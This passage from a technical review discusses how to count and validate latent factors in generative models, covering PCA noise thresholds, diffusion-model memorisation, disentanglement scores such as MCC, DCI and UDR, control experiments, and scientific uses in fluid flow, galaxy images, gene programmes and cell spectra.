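Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue tends to the same value as for pure noise, and its eigenvector is unrelated to the factor. *Mathematics of Data Science* illustrates this with 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples, where the threshold is about 0.71. A factor with variance 1.5 produces an eigenvalue clearly separate from the rest, but when the variance is 0.5, the histogram of eigenvalues looks just like that of pure noise. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) gives the threshold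 as σ²√(p/n) when the noise has variance σ² instead of one. The threshold approaches zero as the number of samples grows relative to the number of dimensions.

PCA distorts even a factor above the threshold. For example, a factor with variance 1 in 100 dimensions has a true eigenvalue of 2. With 400 samples, PCA gives an eigenvalue of about 2.5 and a direction that is about 39 degrees off. With 10,000 samples, the eigenvalue is about 2.02 and the direction is about 8 degrees off. A statistician can correct the inflated eigenvalue by solving the formula for β, but according to *Mathematics of Data Science*, it is unclear how to improve the direction without prior knowledge. The direction matters more for interpretation because it determines what a traversal shows. In the example of the four zeros, a 45-degree rotation was enough to replace size and elongation with height and width.

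Counting the eigenvalues above the noise range is often too crude, because real noise may not be Gaussian or equally strong in every measurement. A common alternative is to shuffle each measurement's values independently across the data points, which destroys the relations between measurements but keeps their individual distributions. Only singular values larger than those of the shuffled data then count as signal.

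### Is MNIST too small to show height?

Sorrenson and colleagues suggest that MNIST, which has a quarter as many training images as EMNIST, may be too small to reveal the height variable that GIN learned from EMNIST. Most earlier studies did not report a height variable, but this is weak evidence for their suggestion because those studies also used different models, such as InfoGAN, and either the model or the dataset could explain the difference.

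The linear baseline is another reason for doubt. In 784 dimensions, its threshold is 0.11 times the noise variance for MNIST's 60,000 images and 0.06 times for EMNIST's 240,000. Quadrupling the number of images therefore reveals only those additional factors whose standard deviation is between about a quarter and a third of the noise's. Height visibly changes all ten digits, so its standard deviation is unlikely to fall in that narrow range.

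But nonlinear models can need far more data than this baseline implies. In the artificial test, the factors had thousands of times the variance of the noise, so 10,000 points would have been more than enough to detect both factors if the mixing had been linear. GIN still failed, because it also had to recognise the same factor in different clusters. The baseline therefore doesn't rule out that height needs more than 60,000 images. Training GIN on a random quarter of EMNIST would test whether it does.

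### Diffusion models that lose dimensions

Scarce data made GIN use too many variables, but can make a diffusion model use too few. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) defines a memorised data point as one that lies on the surface the model has learned, at a place where that surface has too few dimensions. In the extreme case, the surface has zero dimensions there, and the model can only copy the training image.

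*Losing dimensions* measured this shrinkage in diffusion models trained on five image collections, including MNIST and photographs of faces, using 38 training sets per collection that ranged from two images to the full set. The estimated dimension was stable for training sets of around 10,000 images or more, fell gradually between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero for smaller sets, though the exact range depended on the dataset. For MNIST, the paper places the transition from memorising to generalising between 4,000 and 32,000 images, so the full dataset is only about twice the upper limit.

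In a test on artificial data, the dimensions with the largest variance disappeared first. The points had 30 coordinates but varied in only seven of them, two with a variance of 1 and five with a variance of 0.3. A network trained on enough data found all seven dimensions. With less data, the network kept only the five narrower dimensions over a range of low noise levels. At still lower noise levels, those five should disappear too.

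When data are scarce, the most prominent variation is lost first. A possible explanation is that the same number of points leaves wider gaps along a direction in which they are more spread out, so the points become isolated there sooner. PCA, by contrast, misses the faint factors. Because the errors differ in this way, there is no general rule for correcting a count of factors obtained from too little data.

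The quality of the generated images is not a reliable warning either. In *Losing dimensions*, many of the images looked foggy and pale when the models were trained on an intermediate amount of data. With even less data, the images became clear again because the models were reproducing training images. Generated faces did not look noticeably foggy with any amount of data.

Memorisation also changes what the internal variables of a network represent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a small denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from its input. They proved that a memorising network stores raw training examples in its weights, which gives "localized, spiky representations". A variable in such a network may respond to one particular image, so a factor name given to it would describe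 that image rather than a real factor.

The geometric framework paper also cites earlier findings that duplicated training images and highly specific labels contribute to memorisation. This is another reason to be cautious about dividing digits into ever finer styles.

### Models trained on separate halves

Two models trained on different images from the same source should agree if they have learned the distribution and not just their training sets. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of denoising networks on subsets with no images in common (*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*). When the subsets were large enough, the two networks learned nearly the same density. The training sets shown on their poster, *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometric-adaptive harmonic bases*, range from one image to 10,000.

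In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) repeated the comparison with 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 images per subset. They used two network designs and several collections of photographs, and started both models in each pair from the same random noise. With 1,000 images or fewer, the models largely reproduced their training images. In the main experiment, on faces of 64 by 64 pixels, models trained on 3,000 or more images generated images that were no closer to their own training set than to the other subset. The two models' outputs became more similar as the subsets grew. The subset size at which memorisation ended varied with image resolution and network capacity.

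A linear calculation explains part of this pattern. The best linear method for removing noise of variance σ² keeps a share λ / (λ + σ²) of the signal along a direction with variance λ. Wang and colleagues show that, on average, limited data have the same effect as replacing σ² with a larger value κ. If σ² is 0.1 and κ is 0.3, a direction with variance 10 keeps 97% of its signal instead of 99%, but a direction with variance 0.1 keeps only 25% instead of 50%. The model therefore removes more of the faint variation along with the noise, which pulls its images towards the average.

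The deep networks showed the same tendency once they had stopped memorising. With 3,000 images, generated faces resembled an average face and had smoother textures. They varied too little along the low-variance directions, an error that disappeared at about 30,000 images. Disagreement between subsets also fell mostly along the high-variance directions, while along the low-variance ones it fell little or even rose. The linear theory is only a rough guide to these results. The networks disagreed much more than it predicts, and its predictions of which starting points would lead to disagreement had a rank correlation of just 0.33 with the results.

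The linear theory describes models that generalise, and Wang and colleagues exclude memorisation from its scope. It therefore does not necessarily contradict *Losing dimensions*, where the directions of high variance were lost first. A model with enough data to generalise may get faint details wrong, while the main factors can collapse in a model with too little data.

Agreement between diffusion models is also limited evidence about latent variables. A diffusion model learns the score, which the data distribution determines uniquely. Wang and colleagues point out that the latent spaces of VAEs and GANs are not uniquely determined in this way, because they can still be rotated. More data can remove disagreement caused by sampling, but not disagreement caused by a lack of identifiability.

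### How many samples would be enough?

How much data a model needs depends on what it has to learn. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* compares learning the density of data on a k-dimensional surface with learning the surface's geometry. The error in the estimated density falls only as N to the power −1/k, where N is the number of samples. For a ten-dimensional surface, which is within the range that Pope and colleagues estimated for MNIST, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. The paper proves that a diffusion model with only a coarse estimate of the score can learn the geometry at a rate close to 1/N, so doubling the data roughly halves the error.

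A model might therefore find the right surface, and the right number of dimensions, long before it learns how the data are distributed on that surface. The proof behind GIN compares the densities of an image under different labels, so it relies on the distribution, which is harder to learn. If the factors are Gaussian, as GIN assumes, the distribution should be easier to learn than this rate suggests.

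Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gave the first guarantee for recovering nonlinear factors from a limited sample. Their theorem covers training a network to distinguish real pairs of a data point and a conditioning variable from randomly shuffled ones. They measure the error by certain second derivatives, which are all zero if each true factor depends on only one latent variable. These derivatives are also zero if the latent variables are a rotation of the true factors, so small values are necessary for recovery but not sufficient.

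Lyu and Fu's upper limit on the average squared error falls at best like N to the power −1/4, where N is the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. One term in the limit grows with the complexity of the network, and another grows if the network is too simple to represent the solution. More data reduces only the first. The constants can be enormous because they increase exponentially with a bound on the network's output, so the theorem does not give a practical number of samples.

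Their experiments show the trade-off more clearly. With two true factors and 5,000 or 10,000 samples, recovery improved as the network's layers widened from 4 to 64 units, then worsened as they widened further to 512. In a second test, recovery began to decline at 128 units with 5,000 samples and at 256 units with 10,000, so the larger dataset could support a larger network. Avoiding an oversized network does not guarantee good recovery, however, since GIN split a factor even with fewer than half as many weights as data points.

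Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, offers a much more definite answer. Jiang measures the error ε as one minus the mean correlation coefficient and claims that the required number of samples is proportional to

d / (ε² · Δ),

where d is the number of factors and Δ is the smallest KL divergence between the factor distributions of any two labels. For an error of 0.1, Jiang recommends about 500 · d / Δ samples. With Δ = 1, GIN's 22 variables would need only 11,000 images.

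Jiang's own experiments give little reason to trust this number. According to the formula, going from 500 to 10,000 samples should reduce the error by 78%. Across the 15 training configurations Jiang tried, the most favourable trend was a reduction of about 0.4%. Jiang reports an error of 0.1 in one experiment with ten factors, 5,000 samples and Δ = 1, but errors between 0.53 and 0.65 in another with the same three values. Jiang attributes the lack of improvement to the training procedure. When training started near the true solution, the error fell as the sample grew, but only from 0.58 to 0.51.

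The role of Δ in Jiang's formula is also hard to reconcile with the behaviour of GIN. For two Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1, Δ is half the squared distance between their centres, so it rises from 8 to 18 as the distance grows from 4 to 6. Under the formula, the clusters then need less than half as much data, but Sorrenson and colleagues found that clusters further apart needed more.

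## What checks can tell a recovered factor from an artefact?

A researcher can draw an importance spectrum and traversals for any trained model, whether or not its latent variables match anything real. A check is more useful if a mistaken reading would probably fail it. The most direct checks use data generated from known factors.

### Matching latent variables with known factors

The usual measure for such data is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. One runs a sample of data through the encoder and computes the correlation between every latent variable and every true factor, ignoring the sign. One then pairs each factor with a different latent variable so that the correlations add up to as much as possible, and averages over the pairs.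 Suppose the correlations are:

| | Latent variable 1 | Latent variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Line thickness | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Latent variable 1 is the better match for both factors, but it can be paired with only one. Pairing it with slant leaves thickness with a correlation of 0.1, for an average of 0.45. Pairing it with thickness leaves slant with 0.7, for an average of 0.65. The MCC is the higher of the two averages, 0.65.

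An MCC can't be read as a percentage of success, because latent variables that mix factors can still score highly. If a model rotates two independent factors of equal variance by 45 degrees, each latent variable is an even blend of both, but all four correlations have magnitude 0.71, so the MCC is also 0.71. A rotation of 20 degrees gives an MCC of 0.94. Ordinary correlation also understates matches that are exact but nonlinear. If a latent variable is the cube of a Gaussian factor, their correlation is only 0.77, while the rank correlation that some papers use instead is 1.

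In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues reviewed 62 conference papers on recovering hidden factors. Of these, 25 relied on MCC and another nine used R², the share of each factor's variance that can be predicted from all the latent variables together. R² can't detect a rotation, because rotating the latent variables blends them without losing any information. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC for single variables and R² for groups of them.

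A high MCC supports the claim that the latent variables match the true factors, but only for the dataset used to compute it. Applying the result to handwriting requires assuming that handwriting shares whatever properties of the artificial data made recovery possible.

### Five other scores

Researchers also use several disentanglement scores, which *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) summarises. All of them require known factors.

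| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | One factor stays fixed while the others vary, and a linear classifier has to work out which one from the latent variables |
| FactorVAE score | The same task, but the guess depends on which latent variable varied least |
| SAP | For each factor, the gap in predictive accuracy between the best and second-best latent variables |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | The same kind of gap, measured in mutual information |
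| DCI disentanglement | High if each latent variable helps to predict only one factor |

*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) points out that MIG doesn't penalise a latent variable for holding several factors. For example, suppose the shapes and colours in a dataset are each numbered from 0 to 9, and one latent variable equals ten times the shape number plus the colour number. If the other variables are noise, MIG is at its maximum of one for both factors. DCI disentanglement would be low, because the same variable predicts both.

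Scores that measure the gap between the best and second-best variables can also fall when the second-best improves, even if no information is lost. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) gives an example with shape and colour where a change to one latent variable should raise the scores, but SAP drops from 0.25 to 0.15, and MIG and DCI also fall. On dSprites, most of the common scores rise and fall together, MIG and DCI most closely, but *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) warns that this does not mean they measure the same thing.

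Most of these scores are designed for factors that each lie along a latent axis, but Saha and colleagues search for other directions. They fix one factor, vary the rest, encode the images and find the direction in which the codes vary least, since that direction should belong to the fixed factor. On Shapes3D, this raised the MIG of one type of autoencoder from 0.08 to 0.67. The model had separated the factors well, but along directions that the ordinary score does not measure. The search needs known factors, so it can't be used on a model of EMNIST.

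### Scores that mislead

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on latent variables that they defined by formula instead of training an encoder, so any wrong result came from the score and not from training.

Correlated factors are one source of error in the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Suppose the latent variables are 2 × slant + thickness and slant + 2 × thickness, and both factors have a variance of one. If the factors are independent, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99, even though the blends are the same. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, the MCC reached 0.97 for blended variables. Correlation doesn't raise the MCC for every blend. After a rotation of 45 degrees, one variable is the difference between the factors, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers the MCC from 0.71 to 0.60. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors, but R² ignores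 blending, so it can't show whether each latent variable matches a single factor.

MCC also fails to penalise missing factors. It averages only over matched pairs, so a model that captures one of ten factors perfectly and omits the other nine scores 1.0. Counting each unmatched factor as zero would give 0.1. Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent about whether DCI has the same fault. Their summary reports a perfect score with nine factors missing, but their detailed results show the score declining steadily.

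It is not always clear which factors a model should contain. In one example, someone records the temperature, resistance, current and voltage of an electric circuit. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A model that contains only temperature and current loses no information, but none of the scores accounts for this when a missing factor depends on two others, as voltage does. The same circuit can therefore have two or four factors, depending on the level of description.

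Extra latent variables can make MCC too low and DCI too high. If a model stores each factor as a sine and a cosine, MCC pairs the factor with only one of them and comes to about 0.85. With ten variables per factor, MCC falls to about 0.65, even though every factor is still fully recoverable. For thoroughly blended variables, DCI rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of latent variables per factor grew from 1.5 to 10. This matters for flows, which have far more latent variables than factors.

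Finally, MCC can be high for random numbers, because the matching picks out whichever correlations happen to be large. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many latent variables as data points. They advise against trusting MCC when the ratio of latent variables to data points exceeds 0.1, but this is a crude guide because noise can score very differently at the same ratio. They approximate the score for noise as √(2 · log m / n), where m is the number of latent variables and n the number of data points. This gives 0.57 for 5 variables and 10 points, but 0.11 for 500 variables and 1,000 points. They also recommend calculating the score for random numbers with the same m, n and number of factors, and reporting it next to the model's, which is safer than relying on the ratio.

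### Ranking runs by agreement

Without known factors, a researcher can still compare trained models with one another. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) introduced a way of doing this for VAEs, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR). The idea is that models that separate the factors should be alike apart from the order and sign of their variables, whereas models that blend factors can do so in endlessly different ways. The procedure is:

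1. Train the same VAE several times with different random seeds.
2. For each pair of models, measure the similarity between every latent variable of one and every latent variable of the other, for instance by rank correlation, and leave out inactive variables.
3. For each remaining variable, square its highest similarity and divide by the sum of its similarities.
4. Average these values over both models to get a score for the pair, and give each model the median score of its pairs.

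A variable with similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to the variables of another model scores 0.81. A variable with similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 scores 0.25, because its content is spread over two of the other model's variables.

In a test on 5,400 VAEs, covering six model types and three datasets, UDR often ranked the models more accurately than scores that use the true factors. This makes it a useful response to the experiment by Locatello and colleagues, who found no label-free measure that identified the good runs.

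UDR also doesn't require deciding in advance which factors are correct. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by two coordinates along the sides or by a distance and a direction. A model that learned one description would score poorly on MCC if the dataset's designer had chosen the other, but either description can score well on UDR, provided that the runs agree.

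Disagreement between training runs is more informative than agreement. If two runs fit the data equally well but each run's variables are mixtures of the other's, at most one run can match the true factors. Agreement shows only that training reliably leads to the same variables.

### Comparing two decoders

UDR compares the values that encoders assign to images. Galperin and Köthe propose a measure that compares what the decoders do. It takes column i of one decoder's Jacobian and column j of the other's, finds the angle θ between them, and averages

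−½ log(1 − cos² θ)

over many points. Columns at right angles give zero, an angle of 45 degrees gives 0.35, and 10 degrees gives 1.75. The measure grows without limit as the columns become parallel, which means that both variables change the pixels in the same proportions. One should take both columns at the same image, which generally has a different latent vector in each model. The lengths of the columns play no role, so unlike manifold entropy, the measure contains no information about importance.

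They tried it on their ten-dimensional torus, comparing each of two trained flows with the true decoder. The table of values was diagonal for the flow trained with a penalty on columns that are not at right angles, so each latent variable matched one true angle or radius. The table had no visible pattern for the flow trained by maximum likelihood alone. An ordinary table of correlations between true and learned variables led to the same conclusion.

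The torus result shows that the measure can detect recovery when the true decoder is available, but it isn't evidence that two trained decoders are right when they agree. The penalty also suited these data, because the angles and radii of the torus change the data in perpendicular directions.

### When agreement has another cause

PCA is the simplest example of how separate fits can agree on the wrong factors. It would find size and elongation in both of two large halves of a collection of handwritten zeros, even if the writers had varied height and width. Deep models can share a bias too. VAEs tend to learn decoders whose Jacobian columns are at right angles, so a hundred of them might agree on the same wrong variables.

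The training objective can also make models agree. Galperin and Köthe's reconstruction loss puts the knee after whatever number of core variables they choose, so two flows trained with the same number would probably agree on where it falls. The choice of runs may add to the agreement. Training with this loss always diverged eventually, so the researchers stopped after ten passes through the data and analysed runs that had not yet diverged.

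Models trained on the same data can agree on an artefact of that data. In models trained on EMNIST, Galperin and Köthe found latent variables that produce sharp edges and what look like compression artefacts. These variables appeared consistently across many models, including GIN and a flow that receives the digit label as an input. In GIN they ranked 34th, 39th and 53rd by manifold entropy. Galperin and Köthe suspect that they come from the way the dataset was prepared. If so, they describe a real property of the image files but not how people write, and they would still pass a test of agreement between models.

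Repetition by a different team can rule out some causes of false agreement, such as a programming error or a lucky choice of seeds. Li, Hooi and Lee (2019), in *Identifying Through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations*, presented iFlow, a normalizing flow designed to recover the true latent variables. Deprez, Rijsdijk and colleagues (2021) repeated the study in *[Re] Reproducing 'Identifying through flows for recovering latent representations'* and made their code public. If a repetition uses the same artificial data and the same score, it also relies on the same assumptions about the data and is subject to the same faults in the score. Its success would therefore provide little evidence that the model recovers factors from other kinds of data.

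### Removing the signal

A control experiment can show whether a reading depends on what it is supposed to measure. To test a knee, one can train the same model on images whose strokes have been removed by shuffling each pixel's values among images of the same digit. This destroys the relations between pixels but keeps the number of images, the labels and each pixel's brightness values. If a knee of similar sharpness appears in the same place, it comes from the model or from single pixels, not from factors that affect many pixels together. Some decline is expected even after shuffling, because the corners of EMNIST images hardly vary. If the knee disappears, the relations between pixels produced it, though each variable before the knee may still be a blend of factors.

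For scores such as MCC, an untrained network is a stricter control than random numbers. If an invertible network initially almost copies its input, its latent variables resemble pixels, and the brightness of a pixel may well correlate with the position of a shape. Only the improvement in score over the untrained network is due to training.

The control already proposed for GIN's traversals was to shuffle the digit labels before training. This tests whether the identifiability theorem explains GIN's variables, not whether the variables are correct. If slant and line thickness still had separate variables after the shuffle, those variables could be correct, but the theorem would not be the reason.

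Another control tests the combined effect of the variables that a researcher has dismissed as noise. Galperin and Köthe note that setting some of a flow's latent variables to zero can make it work as a bottleneck. For GIN, one could encode real digits, set all 762 variables after the 22nd to their class means, and compare the decoded images with the originals. This is stricter than inspecting traversals one at a time, because faint effects add up. If each of the 762 variables shifts the image by 0.1 and the shifts are at right angles, the total shift is 0.1 × √762, or about 2.8. Passing the test would support the claim that a few variables account for nearly everything, but not that those variables are readable or correspond to real factors.

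### Training on separate halves

Two models trained on separate halves of the data should find the same variables if the data determine them. We can check this by matching their latent variables on test images that neither model has seen, separately for each digit. Pooling the digits can make unrelated variables look correlated. Suppose the test images contain equally many ones and zeros, and that slant in one model and loop size in the other both have a mean of −2 for ones and 2 for zeros, with a standard deviation of 1 within each digit. Even if the two variables are uncorrelated within each digit, their correlation over both digits is 0.8.

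Matching by digit could also reveal a factor that the second model has split, because a single variable in the first model would then match different variables in the second for different digits. With 784 latent variables and EMNIST's 4,000 test images per digit, the approximation for noise gives a correlation of about 0.06, so chance would not explain a high correlation.

This check can refute a count of factors or a claim of recovery that depends on which images were in the training set, but it cannot detect artefacts caused by something both halves share, such as the cropping, the scaling or the model's inductive biases.

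### Setting a factor by hand

Changing a true factor on purpose would give the most direct evidence that a latent variable matches it. For line thickness, one could ask people to write the same digits with a thin pen and a thick one, process both sets of images in the same way, and encode them. If one latent variable matches thickness, only that variable should change between the two pens.

Suppose the thickness variable rises by 1.8 standard deviations and the upper-width variable by 0.6. The thickness variable then accounts for 1.8² / (1.8² + 0.6²), or 90%, of the squared change. Some scores summarise such responses. Joshi and colleagues describe one of them, T-MEX, as measuring how selectively latent variables respond to interventions. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes that another, the Interventional Robustness Score, does not correlate consistently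 with other disentanglement scores. It therefore seems best to report the individual changes as well.

If people write larger with a thick pen, the intervention changes two factors, and two variables would change in a correct model. Slanting existing images by computer gives more control, but the result may differ from the slant that a hand produces. The test only covers factors that someone has thought of and can set, so it can confirm or refute a label such as "line thickness" but cannot show that a list of factors is complete.

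### The three claims and their checks

The table lists the strongest check available for each claim. The strongest check for readability is a test with people, such as the one Ross and colleagues ran with sliders, because neither MCC nor agreement between runs measures whether anyone understands a variable.

| Claim | Strongest available check | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A few latent variables account for nearly everything that matters | Fix all the other variables at once and compare the decoded images with real ones | The images lose visible detail |
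| Each of these variables has one effect that a person can name | Ask people to reproduce target images with the variables as sliders, and to name each slider independently, starting from typical images | People cannot reach the targets, choose conflicting names, or see the effect change from image to image |
| The variables match the true factors | Set one factor physically, hold the others fixed and record which latent variables change | Several variables change substantially, or none does |

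## Do these readings hold up in scientific data and large models?

In a simulation, researchers choose the true factors and can compare them with a VAE's latent variables after training. Jacobsen and Duraisamy (2022), in *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders*, did this for fluid flowing through porous material, and *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* does it for images of galaxies. With living cells, nobody knows the factors beforehand, so a scientist has to name the VAE's latent variables after training. *Disentangled representation learning with DRVI*, a tutorial for the scvi-tools software library, shows how to do this for gene expression. Premachandran, Bhuyan and Tadesse (2026), in *Pic2Spec*, do it for a model that predicts a cell's chemical spectrum from an ordinary microscope image.

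| Source | Data | Latent variables | Where their meaning comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobsen and Duraisamy | 512 simulated flows | 2 | Comparison with two known parameters |
| *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* | 16,384 simulated galaxy images | 10 | Known parameters, supplied during training |
| scvi-tools | 2,000 genes in 32,484 immune cells | 128 | The genes that each variable affects most |
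| Premachandran and colleagues | 206 T cells, 209 B cells and 447 bacteria | 100 | Changes in the spectrum and in cell shape |

### Flow through porous material

The simulated material is a square with an injection well in one corner and a production well in the opposite corner. Two numbers determine how easily fluid passes through each point, each setting the strength of one fixed spatial pattern. The VAE receives only the pressure and velocity on a 65 by 65 grid, and ideally its two latent variables would match the two numbers.

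Training could end in a poor local optimum where the latent variables contain no information and the decoder always outputs the average flow. To locate these optima, Jacobsen and Duraisamy followed straight lines through the space of network weights from ten random starting points to one good solution, and found a region of poor optima in between. They found none along 1,000 random directions from the good solution, although that is a small sample in a space of about 800,000 weights. To avoid these optima, they start training with a KL penalty weight of about 10⁻⁷ and raise it only once the reconstructions are accurate.

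This failure is easy to notice because the reconstructions are poor. A VAE can also fail to separate the parameters without this showing in its loss. Two VAEs that differed only in their initial weights reached losses of −9.50 and −9.42, but one separated the two parameters almost perfectly and the other mixed them. Jacobsen and Duraisamy trained ten VAEs on each of five sample sizes, from 32 to 512 simulations. The reconstructions improved with more data, but the separation of the parameters still varied greatly between runs.

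They attribute this partly to the rotational freedom of a standard Gaussian, which looks the same from every angle. In a further test, the two parameters formed four clusters at the corners of a square, and an ordinary VAE never separated them. When the VAE could learn a latent distribution without this symmetry, about half of 50 runs separated the parameters. In the other runs, the latent space was rotated by about 45 degrees.

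Labels helped more. When Jacobsen and Duraisamy supplied the true parameters for about 1% of the simulations (roughly five), the VAEs began to separate the parameters consistently. With 3% to 8%, the latent variables were nearly identical from run to run, while the training loss stayed the same. This is encouraging for laboratories that can measure the suspected factors independently in a few samples. But a larger model would probably need more labels, because a rotation of 22 variables has 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 angles, compared with one for a rotation of two variables.

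### Galaxies with known shapes

Five parameters determine each simulated galaxy image: brightness, radius, two components of the distortion of the galaxy's shape by gravity, and the amount of blur. Aux-VAE, the model in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, receives some or all of these parameters during training. It reserves one latent variable for each parameter it receives and compares that variable with a narrow Gaussian centred on the parameter's value. The Gaussian has variance 1/n for n training images, so with 16,384 images its standard deviation would be 1/128, on a scale where each parameter runs from 0 to 1. Further penalties push each reserved variable to correlate with its own parameter and with no other.

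The paper scores a model by taking each parameter's highest correlation with any latent variable and dividing it by the sum of that parameter's correlations, so correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9. When the models could use all five parameters, Aux-VAE scored 0.88 and its rival IDVAE scored 0.65. A β-VAE, which uses no parameters, scored 0.48. The method evidently works as intended, but its penalties favor nearly the same correlations that the score measures. The researchers therefore imposed the match between latent variables and parameters, and it can't count as a discovery.

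The withheld parameters are a better test of discovery. When Aux-VAE received only the radius and the two distortion components, its unreserved variables jointly represented brightness. When it received only brightness and blur, adding noise to the unreserved variables badly damaged the images, so these variables must have contained much of the missing information about size and shape. Aux-VAE can thus capture a factor that nobody supplied, but it does not give that factor its own variable. The design deliberately leaves the unreserved variables free to mix so that reconstructions stay accurate.

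The paper proposes training the model without a candidate measurement, then checking whether that measurement matches a learned variable. This test would come closer to discovery because training would not have forced the match.

### Gene programmes in immune cells

A gene programme is a set of genes that cells switch on together. Moinfar and Theis introduced DRVI in 2024 to find such programmes without labels. According to the scvi-tools documentation page *DRVI*, the decoder processes each latent variable separately and then, by default, adds up their contributions to each gene's expression.

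This restriction rules out many blends. Suppose a gene's expression is z₁² + 2z₂². If we rotate the latent variables by 45 degrees, this becomes 1.5w₁² + w₁w₂ + 1.5w₂². The decoder can only add a contribution from w₁ to one from w₂, so it can't produce the w₁w₂ term and can't use the rotated variables. The restriction doesn't rule out rotations when the contributions are linear, because they remain additive. The assumption of additivity could also be wrong for some genes, for instance if one signal activates a gene only when another is present.

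To interpret a trained model, a researcher ranks the latent variables by their effect on the reconstruction, drops the inactive ones and lists the genes that each remaining variable affects most. In the tutorial's example, the third variable strongly affects GNLY and GZMB, genes typical of killer cells. The fourth affects TCL1A and CD79A, which are typical of B cells.

How closely a gene appears tied to a single latent variable depends on the gene score. The score that scvi-tools recommends moves each latent variable through its range and favours genes that respond mainly to one variable. It gives TCL1A a value of 1.26 for the fourth variable and less than 0.002 for each of the other four leading variables. A second score averages the effects over the observed cells and does not favour specific genes. It gives TCL1A 7.2 for the fourth variable, but also 2.5 for the first and 2.1 for the third.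 The fourth variable is still the best match, but the recommended score alone makes the others appear to have almost no effect on the gene.

Experts annotated 16 cell types in the dataset. DRVI never receives these labels, so they provide an independent check on a latent variable that is active only in B cells. However, such a variable corresponds to a cell type that was already known. The tutorial also calls unidentified variables with high gene scores "promising candidates for further investigation". These have no labels to check against, so testing them would require an experiment that activates the supposed programme in living cells.

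scvi-tools argues that the names can't bias what the model finds, because researchers add them afterwards. That is true, but the naming can still go wrong, since a long list of genes gives an expert many chances to recognise something familiar. The tutorial also warns that the numbering of the variables changes with the run and the initialisation. Whether the gene lists stay the same is the more important question, and the tutorial trains only one model.

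### Chemical spectra from microscope images

A Raman spectrum shows how the molecules in a cell scatter laser light, and its peaks indicate substances such as proteins and nucleic acids. Measuring one takes expensive equipment and up to a minute per cell. Pic2Spec's encoder receives only a microscope image. One decoder reconstructs the image and another predicts the spectrum.

The predicted spectra had a median correlation of 0.94 with the measured ones for both types of immune cell. Premachandran and colleagues report testing on 123 T cells and 125 B cells, but they set aside only 10% of about 200 cells of each type. These counts must therefore include each cell six times, once as measured and five times in altered copies, which leaves about 21 different cells per type. A high correlation is also easy to achieve. A simpler network without a probabilistic latent space often scored higher,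 even though it tended to predict smooth, average-looking spectra.

To interpret the latent variables, Premachandran and colleagues changed them one at a time and recorded the effect on the spectrum. Most variables mainly changed its overall intensity, and a few changed the ratios between peaks, which depend on the cell's composition. They conclude that the model separates intensity from composition. However, they had scaled every measured spectrum to the same total area before training, which removes most real differences in overall intensity. They had also made altered copies of each spectrum, randomly raising or lowering the intensity by up to 10%. The intensity variables might reflect this processing more than anything in the cells.

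For one of the variables that affect composition, they compared cells with low and high values. The median cell area fell from about 1,250 pixels to 1,050, and the aspect ratio fell from 1.2–1.5 to 0.4–0.6. They take this as a link between a cell's shape and its chemistry. The encoder's only input is the image, so the variable had to be linked to the image in some way. Some of the aspect ratios are below one, so they can't be the long side divided by the short side. They may be width divided by height, which changes when a cell is turned by 90 degrees. The training images included copies turned this way, so the variable may partly encode a cell's orientation on the slide.

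The best outside check used bacteria with and without a gene for a green fluorescent protein. A classifier told the two kinds apart with 68% accuracy from the images, about 87% from predicted spectra and 98% from measured spectra. Pic2Spec computes its spectra from the images, so the images must already contain the information, and training on measured spectra evidently made it easier to extract. This is good evidence that the predictions are useful, but it doesn't test what any single latent variable means.

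### How sparse autoencoders find features

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector of activations at every layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates such a vector h by adding up a few directions from a large collection:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and keeps the rest positive. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each entry of z, together with its column of the decoder matrix W₂, is a feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies SAEs with 16,384 features, 64 of them active for each token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it, often with the help of another language model. One can apply the same method to an image-generating diffusion model, whose activation vectors describe parts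 of an image at one step of noise removal.

### Features that change with the seed

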